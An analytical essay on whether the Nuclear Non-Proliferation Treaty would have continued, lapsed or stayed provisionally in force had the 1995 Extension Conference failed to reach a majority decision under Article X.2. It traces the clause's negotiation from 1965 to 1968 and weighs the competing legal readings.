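# Whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have lapsed if the 1995 Extension Conference had failed to decide

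## The treaty, its 25-year clause and the question it left open

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the principal international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. According to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, an overview from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, 191 states have joined it. Most earlier arms control treaties had no end date, but the states that negotiated the NPT could not agree to do the same. In Article X.2, they left its duration to a conference that would meet after 25 years.

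The Review and Extension Conference (the Extension Conference) met in New York in April and May 1995 and extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, as Kimball and Rydell (2020) recount in *The NPT in 1995*, so nobody had to find out what a failure to decide would have meant. Article X.2 has no rule for that case, and governments had disagreed for years about whether the treaty would lapse for all its parties because its term had run out, or continue in force for all of them without a decision. Rajiv Gandhi, the prime minister of India, which was not a party, told the UN General Assembly in 1988 that the NPT "expires in 1995", and Nigeria's delegate used the same verb that October. Thomas Graham, general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, rejected this in *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1989), writing that the treaty would stay in force until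 the parties agreed otherwise.

### The bargain

The treaty's text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, places different duties on two groups of states. Article IX.3 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. Every other party gives up making or acquiring nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are audits and inspections of its civilian nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In exchange, all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to share the technology, and Article VI requires all of them to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the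 arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The five kept their own weapons "for the time being", as George Bunn, who had worked on the treaty as a US government lawyer, wrote in *The NPT and Options for Its Extension in 1995* (1994).

Fear that nuclear weapons would spread to many more countries drove the deal. Bunn recalls that US experts in the mid-1960s thought more than ten further countries could acquire nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them within a decade. The treaty offered each of them some assurance that its neighbours and rivals would abstain too. But a state without nuclear weapons gave up the option of acquiring them when it joined, while Article VI sets no date for disarmament. A permanent treaty would bind such a state to abstain forever in return for a promise with no deadline, so the treaty's length mattered almost as much as its contents.

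### The text of Article X.2

Article X.2 has two sentences. The first requires a conference twenty-five years after the treaty's entry into force, at which the parties must decide whether the treaty is to "continue in force indefinitely" or "be extended for an additional fixed period or periods". The second sets the voting rule: "This decision shall be taken by a majority of the Parties to the Treaty."

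Bunn read the clause as offering three choices. The *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* (1994), written by the Office of the Chief State Law Adviser of South Africa four months before the conference, also counted three. In practice, there was a fourth possible outcome that the clause does not address, which was that the conference would fail to decide.

| Result of the conference | Words in Article X.2 | Further life of the treaty |
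|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | "continue in force indefinitely" | No end date |
| Fixed-period extension | "an additional fixed period" | One further period of stated length |
| Rolling extension | "periods" | Successive fixed periods |
| No decision | None | Not stated |

The clause sets a date for a conference but does not give the treaty a 25-year term. A reader has to infer a first term, if there was one, from the words "extended" and "additional". The clause also uses different verbs for the two options, since the treaty would "continue" indefinitely but "be extended" for a period. It does not list ending the treaty immediately among the choices, or provide for a second conference if the one in 1995 failed.

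Graham considered three ways the conference could have failed: it might never have met, the parties might have boycotted it, or it might have met but not agreed on any of the options. The voting rule made the third a practical danger. A majority of the Parties means more than half of all the states party to the treaty, so abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting against. With 178 parties in 1995, an option needed 90 votes, and nothing in the text guaranteed that any option would get them.

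Treaties commonly settle this point in advance. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that prepared the modern law of treaties, described the usual patterns in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). Many treaties run for a stated number of years or until a stated event. A short first term of five or ten years, with a rule for what comes next, was more common in modern practice. Under such a rule, either the treaty continues indefinitely and each party may leave on notice, or it renews itself for successive periods and a party may leave by giving notice before the current period ends. Under any of these patterns, the parties know their no-decision default, meaning what happens to the treaty if they take no valid decision on its future. Article X.2 sets a fixed date, as such clauses do, but does not provide a default.

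### Withdrawal, review and amendment

Article X.1 lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events. Graham traces the formula to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Withdrawal releases only the withdrawing state, and no article expressly lets a majority dissolve the treaty for everyone. The closest provision is Article X.2, which in Bunn's view permits a form of "group withdrawal", because a majority could choose a short extension and then let the treaty expire.

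Article VIII.3 provides for review conferences. One had to meet five years after entry into force, and a majority of the parties may call for another at each five-year interval. Delegates examine how the treaty is working but have no power over how long it lasts, so a failed review conference has no legal effect on the treaty's duration. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 ended without an agreed declaration, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman 2026) reports that the most recent one, in May 2026, ended in deadlock like those of 2015 and 2022. The treaty stayed in force each time. That record is poor evidence about 1995, though, because the parties met that year both to review the treaty and to decide on its extension, and a failure to decide would have left its duration unsettled.

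States that wanted to repair Article X.2 beforehand, for instance by adding a default, would have had to amend the treaty, which Articles VIII.1 and VIII.2 make very hard. Any party may propose an amendment. The Depositaries (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, which keep the treaty's formal records and convene its conferences) circulate the proposal and call a conference if at least a third of the parties ask for one. A majority of all the parties must then approve the amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal was circulated. A majority of the parties, again including all of those states, must then ratify the amendment, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

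One nuclear-weapon state or one board member can therefore block an amendment. Nobody has such a veto under Article X.2, which requires only a majority of the Parties and does not require ratification. Graham inferred from this difference that the conference could choose how long to extend the treaty but could not attach new substantive conditions to the extension, since that would change the treaty's terms through the easier procedure.

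### The rules for reading and ending a treaty

Because the treaty did not say what would happen if the conference failed to decide, lawyers had to work out the answer from the general law of treaties. The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. South Africa had not joined that convention, but its law advisers applied the rules as customary international law, which binds all states. Graham noted that the United States, also outside the convention, accepted many of its provisions as customary law. Relying on custom also avoids a timing problem, since states began signing the NPT a year before the convention existed.

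Interpretation starts with Article 31 of the convention, which requires readers to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and the rest of the text, so the other articles of the NPT bear on the meaning of Article X.2. Readers must also take account of any later agreement among the parties about what the treaty means, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. The NPT's parties could therefore have largely settled what would happen if the conference failed to decide by agreeing on a reading of the clause at any time before 1995.

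Article 32 treats a treaty's negotiating history, meaning the drafts and statements from when it was written, as a secondary aid to interpretation. This history can confirm a meaning already reached under Article 31, but it can determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or produces an absurd or unreasonable result. A lawyer who finds Article X.2 of the NPT clear can therefore use the drafts of 1965 to 1968 only to confirm that reading, while one who finds it obscure can base the whole answer on them.

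The South African advisers added a principle of effectiveness, under which the better reading of an ambiguous provision is the one that makes the treaty most useful. They also warned that an interpreter who applies this principle may end up amending the treaty without authority. Both points apply with some force here, because the treaty does not say what happens if the conference fails to decide, and any answer has to supply something the drafters left out.

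Article 54 of the convention allows a treaty to end under its own provisions, or at any time by the consent of all the parties. The convention recognises a few further grounds, such as a serious breach or a fundamental change of circumstances, but a deadlocked vote is not one of them. A failed conference could therefore have ended the NPT only if Article X.2, correctly read, contains an end date. The commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* describes how and when a treaty ends under its own terms as "essentially a question of interpreting and applying the treaty".

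If Article X.2 contains no end date, ending the treaty would have required every party's agreement, because termination takes away the rights of all of them. A single state could then have prevented termination by refusing. The NPT needed 43 ratifications to enter into force, those of the three Depositaries and forty other states, but under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it would not have ended merely because withdrawals left it with fewer parties than that.

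### From 1968 to May 1995

The membership figures below, and most of the dates after 1970, come from UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, the 2005 account by Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the Extension Conference. (UNIDIR is the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.)

| Date | Event | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1968 | The treaty opens for signature | |
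| 5 March 1970 | The treaty enters into force | |
| May 1975 | First review conference, in Geneva, agrees a final declaration | 91 |
| August–September 1980 | Second review conference ends without one | 112 |
| August–September 1985 | Third review conference agrees one | 131 |
| August–September 1990 | Fourth review conference ends without one | 140 |
| December 1992 | A UN General Assembly resolution provides for a committee to prepare the 1995 conference | |
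| May 1993 – January 1995 | The preparatory committee holds four sessions | |
| 5 March 1995 | Twenty-five years since entry into force | |
| 17 April 1995 | The Extension Conference opens in New York, with 175 parties attending | 178 |
| 11 May 1995 | The conference extends the treaty indefinitely | |
| 12 May 1995 | The conference closes | |

The treaty reached its 25-year mark on 5 March 1995, six weeks before the conference opened and 67 days before it took its decision. Although the date in Article X.2 had passed with nothing decided about the treaty's future, 175 states still came to New York as its parties. Their conduct counts against the idea that the treaty expired on the anniversary itself. So does the wording of the clause, because a conference that meets "twenty-five years after" entry into force needs parties to vote in it, and a treaty that had already ended would have none.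 Neither point rules out a later lapse, such as at the close of a failed conference. The deadline for meeting was also open to interpretation. Graham, going by the practice for review conferences under other arms control treaties, thought the parties could lawfully hold the conference on any date up to 4 March 1996.

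## How the clause was negotiated between 1965 and 1968

The first drafts of the NPT made the treaty permanent, so they did not have this gap. The US draft of 17 August 1965 provided that it "shall remain in force indefinitely". The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 gave it "unlimited duration", the phrase used in the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and the two governments kept that phrase in the identical drafts they presented on 24 August 1967. All these drafts included a version of the emergency withdrawal clause now in Article X.1. Less than five months after presenting the identical drafts, the two governments replaced "unlimited duration" with a provision for a conference after 25 years.

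The talks took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the US and Soviet delegates co-chaired. Its other members included Italy, Canada, the United Kingdom and eight non-aligned states, among them Egypt (then the United Arab Republic). West Germany and Switzerland had no seats, so they relied on allies or written memoranda. Mohamed Shaker, a member of the Egyptian delegation, later followed the clause from draft to draft in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), a history of the public negotiations. Much of the private bargaining became public in the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a formerly secret official history based on the delegations' telegrams.

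### The case against a permanent treaty

Egypt argued that permanence would make the treaty effective in curbing the spread of nuclear weapons, while Canada thought a treaty with a fixed term might disintegrate when the term ended. William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in 1968 that any deadline would give states a reason to consider acquiring nuclear weapons as soon as it passed.

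US officials had already put a fuller version of this argument to Italy. By July 1967, the Italian embassy in Washington had suggested three ways to let a party leave after the first review conference, five years into the treaty's life. Two required no reasons, and the third allowed a party to leave if it judged that the treaty's purposes or provisions were not being fulfilled. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967) records the American reply that any of these would in effect limit the treaty to five years. The treaty did not prohibit preparations for making weapons, so a party could run power reactors and stockpile plutonium under safeguards. A state that feared its rivals might leave at the five-year mark would have reason to prepare beforehand, and so would its rivals. The Italian diplomat at the meeting said he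 now understood this "eight months pregnant" argument.

Italy still objected to an unlimited term. Its ambassador told Secretary of State Dean Rusk in August 1967 that a permanent commitment by the non-nuclear states would imply a political disparity between them and the nuclear powers. In Geneva on 24 October, the Italian delegate Roberto Caracciolo based his objection more on technological change, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967). He argued that future generations would live in a very different technological setting, and that a treaty that could not adjust to it would be an "iron corset" in danger of bursting. He also said that few treaties had lasted even one generation, so promising that this one would last forever would make it less credible, and that some states might face constitutional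 difficulties in signing it.

Switzerland made the same point about technology in an aide-mémoire (a diplomatic note setting out a government's position) of 17 November 1967. It considered an unlimited commitment hardly conceivable in a field as fast-moving and unpredictable as nuclear science, and proposed a treaty for a definite period, with a conference at the end to decide on renewal. The Swiss also wanted to keep pressure on the nuclear powers, and said that non-nuclear states could not bind themselves indefinitely if those powers made no progress on limiting armaments.

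Another of West Germany's reasons, which Italy shared, was that it relied on its alliance with the United States as a substitute for nuclear weapons of its own, and that alliance, as Bunn points out, was not unlimited. John Simpson's *Options for Enhancing the NPT Review Process* (1995), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, describes the fear that once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, Washington might no longer risk a nuclear war for Western Europe, or might leave NATO. According to Simpson, the worried governments wanted each state to have an unconditional right to leave the treaty after a set number of years, while the treaty itself remained of indefinite duration.

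Opposing an unlimited term therefore did not always mean supporting a treaty that would lapse. Under the Swiss plan, the treaty would have lapsed without a decision to renew it. The arrangement Simpson describes would have let states leave if they wanted to and kept the treaty in force for the rest.

### Italy's amendment

The amendment that Caracciolo introduced on 24 October was closer to the second of these ideas. The treaty would have "a duration of X years" and would renew itself automatically for every party that had not given notice, six months before the expiry date, that it intended to leave. Caracciolo left the number blank so that other delegations could suggest one, but said it should not exceed the term of most ordinary treaties. The October text did not specify how long each renewal would last. A revised version of 23 November settled this by making each further term equal to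 the first. (Graham quotes the November wording under the October date.)

If the first term had been 25 years, the figure Italy itself adopted in February 1968, a party that wanted to leave in March 1995 would have had to give notice by September 1994. It would not have needed to claim an emergency or explain itself to the Security Council. Every party that gave no notice would have been bound until 2020, whatever the others did. Renewal under this rule did not require a collective decision, so the parties could not have failed to make one.

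Caracciolo presented the amendment as a compromise between an unlimited treaty and one with a fixed term. In November, the Italian delegation also argued that a regular exit would put more useful pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm than the emergency withdrawal clause would. Using the emergency clause would be a dramatic step that could set off a series of withdrawals by other states.

### Private talks and the question of deadlock

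The figure of 25 years came up in private before Italy introduced its amendment. When the Italian ambassador asked for a renewable term of 15 years in August 1967, Rusk replied that the Soviet Union would probably not accept less than 25. Rusk based this on talks in June with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Shaker mentions another possible reason for the number, that the nuclear age was barely 25 years old.

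On 21 October, the US delegation in Geneva sent Washington two possible compromises. In the first, a conference would decide by majority vote whether parties could denounce the treaty after 25 years. The delegation thought a majority would almost certainly refuse if the treaty was working, and that West Germany and Italy would not regard this as a real right to leave. The second gave each party its own right to denounce the treaty after 25 years, once a conference had discussed how the treaty was working. Three days later, members of the Soviet delegation said privately that they saw some merit in deciding on an extension after a suitably long period, but thought a state leaving at that point should still have to use the emergency clause. Washington authorised the second compromise on 30 November, and Foster presented it to the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, on 2 December.

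A few days later, the Soviet delegate Roland Timerbaev asked the Americans Samuel De Palma and Alan Neidle whether the treaty would continue in force or lapse if the conference could not decide on its extension. Their first reaction was that this was a remote possibility, and that a conference in difficulty would presumably go on until it reached some decision. The American delegation then asked Washington for authority to tell the Soviets that the treaty would continue in force until the conference decided, because the text would specify no fixed duration.

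So at least one negotiator raised the problem of a conference that reached no decision, and the American delegation favoured continuation. That is the most direct evidence from the negotiations, but the official history's account of the duration talks records no reply from Washington and no Soviet agreement. The exchange was also private, so other governments could have accepted the treaty without knowing of it.

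It also concerned an earlier draft. The reason the delegation gave still applies to Article X.2, which likewise specifies no fixed duration. However, the December draft gave each party a right to denounce the treaty, and the Americans understood that the six months for doing so would run from the end of the conference. A state unhappy with continuation could therefore have left. Under the final text, it could have left only under the emergency clause, so continuation after a deadlock would have been a much heavier commitment.

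At their last meeting of the session, on 15 December, Roshchin worried that mentioning 25 years would encourage others to ask for less. Foster replied that the 25 years were not meant as a limit, because the US proposal allowed the treaty to be extended afterwards. His reply also favours the view that the treaty would have continued, though he did not explain what would follow if the conference failed to agree on an extension.

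### The Soviet redraft of January 1968

The final wording of Article X.2 came from Moscow. According to the second part of the history released by the U.S. Department of State (2018), the Soviets returned the US duration proposal in mid-January 1968 without the two sentences that gave each party an explicit right to denounce the treaty after the conference. Adrian Fisher, who was leading the US delegation, objected that a party wishing to leave after 25 years would now depend on the will of the majority or on the emergency clause, and that using the emergency clause for this purpose would dilute its meaning. Roshchin answered that one article should not mention withdrawal twice, and that after 25 years it would not matter how anyone described it.

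Fisher judged that the Soviets were unlikely to change their position in the next two days and recommended presenting the Soviet version. The Americans accepted it as part of a package that included the draft article on safeguards, but reserved the right to propose changes. The two delegations presented identical texts on the afternoon of 18 January, and the wording of the duration clause did not change after that.

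| Date | Text | Rule on duration | If the parties decide nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1965 | US draft | In force "indefinitely" | The treaty continues |
| September 1965 | Soviet draft | "Unlimited duration" | The treaty continues |
| August 1967 | Identical US and Soviet drafts | "Unlimited duration" | The treaty continues |
| October 1967 | Italian amendment | X years, renewed automatically | The treaty continues for every party that has not given notice |
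| December 1967 | US proposal | Conference after 25 years, with a right for each party to denounce the treaty | Continuation, in the US delegation's view |
| January 1968 | Soviet redraft, now Article X.2 | Conference after 25 years decides by majority | Not stated |

In Bunn's account, the drafters took from Italy the idea of successive fixed periods, which survives in the words "period or periods", but rejected easy individual withdrawal. They also left out Italy's express first term and its automatic renewal. The Italian text required a party to act in order to leave, whereas Article X.2 required a majority of the Parties to act in order to extend the treaty, and the drafters did not specify what would follow if they did not. The Soviet delegation had asked about this case some six weeks before it sent back its redraft. The history does not explain why the redraft left the question unsettled.

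### Objections to the 25-year conference

The compromise did not satisfy everyone. Spain wanted the conference after 20 years. The January draft provided for only one review conference, after five years, and Spain thought the following 20 years were too long to rely on the amendment procedure alone. West Germany reportedly preferred a period of five or ten years. When the UN General Assembly debated the treaty in May 1968, Brazil and India objected that a 25-year term would legitimise the unrestricted growth of existing arsenals. Tanzania regretted that developing states would remain technologically backward for that long. These speakers treated the 25 years as a significant commitment, but their objections do not show whether they expected the treaty to end afterwards.

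Italy tried again on 20 February 1968, proposing a 25-year term that would renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice before the term expired. Canada replied that the treaty already dealt adequately with withdrawal. Canada did not want to encourage states to leave after 25 years without taking part in the renewal conference or explaining their departure to the Security Council. The United States also opposed the amendment, arguing that periodic reviews of the treaty would provide much of the flexibility Italy wanted.

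### "How much longer"

Lawyers who later argued for continuation relied mainly on two public statements from early 1968. The first came from Egypt's delegate, Hussein Khallaf, who had supported an indefinite treaty in March 1967. On 20 February 1968, he said Egypt could accept the new paragraph if it had general support and "cannot in any way make possible the termination of the treaty" 25 years after entry into force. Those words are broad enough to cover a lapse through deadlock as well as a vote to end the treaty. They show that Egypt wanted neither, and its acceptance of the text suggests it thought the condition was met. But the drafters added nothing to the clause to guarantee this, and one government's condition does not establish what the others had agreed to. If anything, the fact that Egypt felt the need to state the condition suggests that the clause could be read another way.

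The second statement came from the US representative, who presented the new clause on 18 January and said that the conference would meet "to decide how much longer the treaty should continue". This carries more weight than Egypt's condition because it was a public explanation of the clause by one of the two governments that wrote it. The wording implies that the treaty would continue for some time after the conference, which counts against any power to end it there. It does not settle what would happen if the conference could not agree on how much longer. It can be read to mean that only the length was open, which supports continuation, or that there was no further term without a decision, which supports lapse. The representative also spoke of giving the treaty "a life-span adequate" to support later disarmament measures, a phrase that fits a long first term at least as well as a permanent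 treaty.

During the Senate's 1968 ratification hearings, Senator Cooper asked whether the United States or the Soviet Union had opposed Article X, and if so, why. The State Department replied that both had originally wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, and quoted the American statement at Geneva to explain why they had changed the text. The answer confirms how the US government described the compromise, but it does not address deadlock at an extension conference, which Cooper had not asked about.

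## Would the treaty have continued or lapsed?

If the Extension Conference had ended without a majority for any option, lawyers could have given three answers to the question of whether the NPT was still in force.

| Reading | The treaty after a failed conference | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | In force for all parties, with no end date | Graham argued for it in detail in 1989 |
| Lapse | Ended for all parties | India and Nigeria spoke of expiry in 1988 |
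| Provisional force | In force until the parties take the decision they still owe | US negotiators came close to it in 1967, when discussing an earlier draft |

Only the case for continuation has been fully argued in print. India and Nigeria gave no legal reasons for their statements, so most of the reasoning for lapse below is reconstructed from the treaty's text and drafting record, as is most of the reasoning for provisional force.

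### The case for continuation

Graham was a US government lawyer but wrote in his own name, and a note on his first page states that his views were not necessarily those of his agency or the government. He was also open about his political aim. He thought some developing countries were using talk of an expiry date to press the nuclear powers to disarm, and he feared that their interpretation, if it prevailed, would help them end the treaty.

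He concluded that after either a boycott or a deadlock, the treaty would continue indefinitely until the parties agreed otherwise. The argument has five steps, and the last is a reconstruction.

1. Article X.2 orders a conference but contains no words that end the treaty. Graham concluded that the clause "is not itself a termination provision".
2. The conference could choose only among forms of extension. Graham took this from Shaker, who listed indefinite extension, one fixed period and several fixed periods, and found the conference "apparently not juridically entitled to terminate the NPT".
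3. The drafters wanted to avoid a date on which the treaty might end. Graham's reason was much the same as Foster's in 1968, that a deadline invites states to prepare for nuclear weapons.
4. According to Graham, no country in the negotiations ever argued that the treaty would end after its first 25 years.
5. A treaty can "continue in force" only if it is still in force when the parties decide, and the conference was to meet after the 25 years had passed. Graham did not make this point about the wording.

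The equally authentic French text, printed in the record of the conference's 17th plenary meeting (United Nations, 1995), supports the point about wording. In it, the treaty either "demeurera en vigueur" (will remain in force) indefinitely or "sera prorogé" (will be extended) for one or more additional periods. A treaty that had already ended could not remain in force. The grammar also favours Shaker's view. The conference was to decide "whether" the treaty would continue indefinitely "or" be extended for a period, which most naturally describes a choice between two ways for the treaty to continue. An opponent could answer that "whether" always leaves room for "no", but that reading adds an option that is not in the sentence.

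However, Shaker's conclusion does not by itself establish that the treaty would have continued. He was describing what the conference had the power to decide, and a treaty whose term has run out ends without a decision, just as a lease ends on its last day even if nobody has the power to cancel it early. Graham therefore also had to show that the NPT had no first term that could run out. But he wrote that the treaty entered into force "for a twenty-five year period" and referred elsewhere to its "initially authorized period", which is how a supporter of lapse would describe it. He added that the treaty would continue for a further period after the 25 years, with only the length undetermined, but this assumes the continuation he had to prove.

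His argument from purpose is persuasive up to a point. He warned that if the treaty needed a fresh decision to survive, all the political difficulties of the original negotiation might return. But the drafters did accept some deadlines, since Article X.2 lets a majority extend the treaty for a single fixed period, after which it ends. Graham accepted that even a one-week extension would be technically lawful, though contrary to the spirit of the clause. In January 1995, Ecuador's delegate told the preparatory committee that an extension for a single fixed period would encourage states to plan to produce or acquire nuclear weapons once the treaty expired, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 3rd Meeting (Closed)* (1995).

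So the drafters cannot have thought that every end date was incompatible with the treaty's purpose. The argument supports the narrower claim that they would not have wanted the treaty to end on a date that no majority had chosen. States would have had years to negotiate a replacement if they had known the treaty would run until 2020, but no time if it had lapsed after a deadlock in May 1995.

Graham drew the negotiating history from Shaker's volumes and relied mainly on Egypt's condition and the American statement of 1968. His remark that nobody had argued for ending the treaty after 25 years carries limited weight, because he cited no public debate in which delegates considered a deadlock. He did not cite better evidence for his view, the private exchange of December 1967 in which the US delegation reasoned much as he did two decades later.

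### The case for lapse

On 9 June 1988, at the General Assembly's third special session on disarmament, Rajiv Gandhi proposed that governments start negotiating a new treaty to replace the NPT. Under it, the nuclear-weapon states would accept a binding commitment to eliminate their weapons by 2010, and all other states would undertake not to cross the nuclear threshold. An expiry date in 1995 suited this proposal well. But his statement has almost no weight in interpreting the NPT, because India was not a party to it.

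Nigeria's statement counts for more because Nigeria was a party to the treaty. Its delegate spoke on 20 October 1988 in the First Committee, where the General Assembly debates disarmament. The speech was about security assurances, which are promises by the nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that had given them up. Nigeria wanted a protocol to the NPT that would make such promises legally binding. Until then, the delegate said, some states might have no incentive to endorse an extension of the treaty "when it expires in 1995". The delegate mentioned the expiry only in passing, but the wording implies that the treaty would need an extension to survive.

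Graham knew of no legal authority directly opposed to his own view. The French lawyer Georges Fischer came closest, in his 1971 book *The Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Fischer found the text ambiguous, but concluded from the preparatory work that a majority of the parties could end the treaty after 25 years. Graham tried to reconcile this with Shaker's view by reading Fischer as saying only that a majority could set a future end date, as it would by choosing a fixed period. That is possible, but the more natural reading is that a majority could decide to end the treaty at the conference itself, which Shaker thought the conference could not do.

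On either interpretation, Fischer's view does not support the idea that deadlock would have caused the treaty to lapse, because a majority would have had to act to end it. Suppose that 70 of the 178 parties had voted for indefinite extension, 60 for one fixed period and 48 for a rolling extension. No option would have had the necessary 90 votes, but no party would have voted to end the treaty. Fischer's reading would have mattered if 90 or more parties had voted not to extend the treaty at all.

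The legal case for lapse therefore has to be reconstructed mainly from the clause itself and the reasons for adopting it. The argument has four steps.

1. An "additional" period must follow an earlier one, and to extend something is to prolong what would otherwise end. The earlier period can only be the first 25 years.
2. The clause makes further life depend on a decision by a majority of the Parties. If the treaty continued anyway, a vote for indefinite extension would have no effect. Bunn used the presumption that drafters do not mean to do useless things to interpret the word "periods", and the same presumption applies here.
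3. Italy, Switzerland and West Germany had objected to an unlimited term, and the conference was the compromise. Continuation through inaction would have imposed the unlimited term they had refused. Supporters of permanence could even have brought it about on purpose, since 89 states, exactly half of the parties, were enough to stop any option from passing.
4. Bunn described the threat to vote no at the conference as bargaining leverage for the states without nuclear weapons. That leverage would have been worth little if the treaty continued however they voted.

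The clause does not give a date for the lapse. The anniversary is an implausible date, because the treaty would then have ended before the conference met to extend it. A supporter of lapse could instead argue that the treaty would have ended when a failed conference closed. But it would then have stayed in force past its supposed first term without a decision to extend it, which undermines the inference from "additional" and "extended". The end date would also have depended on whether the delegates closed the conference or suspended it, and Article X.2 does not connect that procedural choice with how long the treaty lasts.

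An "additional" period can also mean one that comes on top of the years the treaty has already run. A guest who has stayed for 25 days can decide to stay an additional week without ever having fixed a day to leave. "Extended" is harder to reconcile with a treaty that had no end date, because people normally extend something that has a limit. But the drafters used that verb only for the fixed periods and wrote "continue" for the indefinite option. If the treaty had been due to end in 1995, every option would have been an extension, and they would have had no obvious reason to change the verb.

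Iran offered some historical support for a first term at the January 1995 meeting. Its delegate said that when the treaty was drafted there had been "a unanimous call for a limited original life-span", with periodic reviews of whether the parties were pursuing the treaty's objectives in a balanced way. The negotiating record contradicts the claim of unanimity, but the statement shows that a party still thought of the 25 years as a limited term a few weeks before they ended.

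Even if the treaty would have continued without a decision, the words calling for one would not have been useless. A vote for indefinite extension would have settled the treaty's duration for good, whereas a deadlock would have left it open to dispute and perhaps to a later vote.

The argument about the states that opposed an unlimited term is more serious, but it applies equally against lapse. The United States, the Soviet Union, Egypt and Canada had all resisted a treaty that might end after a fixed time, and lapse through deadlock would have imposed one on them. Switzerland asked for a treaty that would end for everyone if the parties failed to act, but Italy wanted each party to be able to leave easily while the treaty stayed in force for the rest. Neither continuation nor lapse would have given Italy that, so its objections do not favour either.

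Bunn's point about leverage is good evidence of what states believed they could gain by withholding their votes, but weaker evidence of what the clause meant. A threat to vote no could worry the nuclear powers even if the treaty would legally have survived, because the treaty depended on broad support. Bunn warned that a bare majority for indefinite extension might anger the outvoted states and lead some to withdraw.

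The treaty's purposes do not clearly favour lapse either. Iran and Nigeria could argue that Article VI was part of the bargain, and that automatic continuation would remove a rare opportunity to insist on disarmament. A lapse would have given them that opportunity, but it would also have ended Article VI, the only treaty obligation on the nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament that they could invoke.

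### The case for provisional force

An intermediate view is that after a deadlock the parties would still have had a duty to decide, and the treaty would have stayed in force only until they did. The steps in this argument are again a reconstruction.

1. Article X.2 is mandatory. A conference "shall be convened to decide", and the decision "shall be taken" by a majority.
2. The clause dates the conference but sets no deadline for the decision, so a late decision is still valid.
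3. Parties that have not yet performed a duty under a treaty cannot treat their own failure as a release from the rest of it.
4. The treaty therefore stays in force until the parties decide, and they must keep trying to do so.

Mexico's draft resolution on extension, which the United Nations (1995) circulated in French in early May 1995, described the clause in similar terms. It recalled that the parties "devront décider" (will have to decide) between the options. The draft summarised Article X.2 but did not discuss what would happen if the parties failed to decide. The parties' conduct supports the view that a late decision could be valid, since they made theirs after the anniversary and treated it as valid.

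Among people involved with the treaty, the US delegation came closest to stating this reading, in December 1967. In both its first reaction to the Soviet question and the reply it asked Washington to approve, the delegation treated the decision as postponed and the treaty as still in force in the meantime. Both concerned an earlier draft, however, and the delegation never developed the idea into a legal theory.

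Bunn came close to this view again in 1994, when he thought that without agreed text for a nuclear test ban treaty, there might be "insufficient votes to do anything but recess the extension conference" while the test ban talks went on. A recess would make legal sense only if the treaty continued during it. But Bunn was predicting what delegates might do, and he did not explain the treaty's status during the recess. No lawyer who wrote between 1990 and 1995 is known to have defended provisional force as a reading of Article X.2.

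It fits the text well because it gives meaning both to "continue" and to the requirement of a decision. It also avoids rewarding either side for blocking a majority, because groups that wanted permanence or an end to the treaty would have obtained only a postponement.

Its weakest step is the claim that the parties had a duty to decide. They had to hold a conference to decide, but no state had to vote for an option it opposed. Every delegation could have voted in good faith for its own preference and the conference could still have failed. It is hard to say who would then have broken the duty, or what they would have had to do next. The clause also sets no limit on how long the provisional state could last. If the parties had met every year and failed every year, the treaty would in practice have become permanent, and the states that had refused a permanent treaty would still have had the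 same complaint.

### "Until the parties agree otherwise"

Under Graham's rule, the treaty would have continued after a deadlock, but only until the parties agreed otherwise. In his list of conclusions, he added that they could do so by majority vote. Article X.2 does not say this, and whether it supports the idea depends on what a later majority would have been trying to do.

The conference could not have ended the treaty outright. Graham himself held that it had no power to do so, and the parties could not have gained that power by failing to decide on an extension. Outside Article X.2, termination required every party's consent, and a simple majority could not have amended the treaty over a veto.

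A majority of the Parties might instead have decided later, choosing indefinite extension, one fixed period or several. This has some basis in the text, since the clause gives the choice to a majority of the Parties and sets no deadline. A late decision could even have led to the treaty's end, if the majority had chosen a short fixed period and let it run out.

However, the majority rule applies to "this decision", the one for which the clause convenes a conference. Bunn noted that the NPT provides for only one extension conference, and thought there was a strong case that a second would be illegal. He was criticising a proposal to extend the treaty for two years and hold another extension conference in 1997. If he was right, his objection also limits Graham's rule, because no other meeting could have used the majority rule to set the treaty's duration once the 1995 conference had closed.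 Delegates could have avoided this problem by suspending the conference and resuming it later, since it would have remained the same conference.

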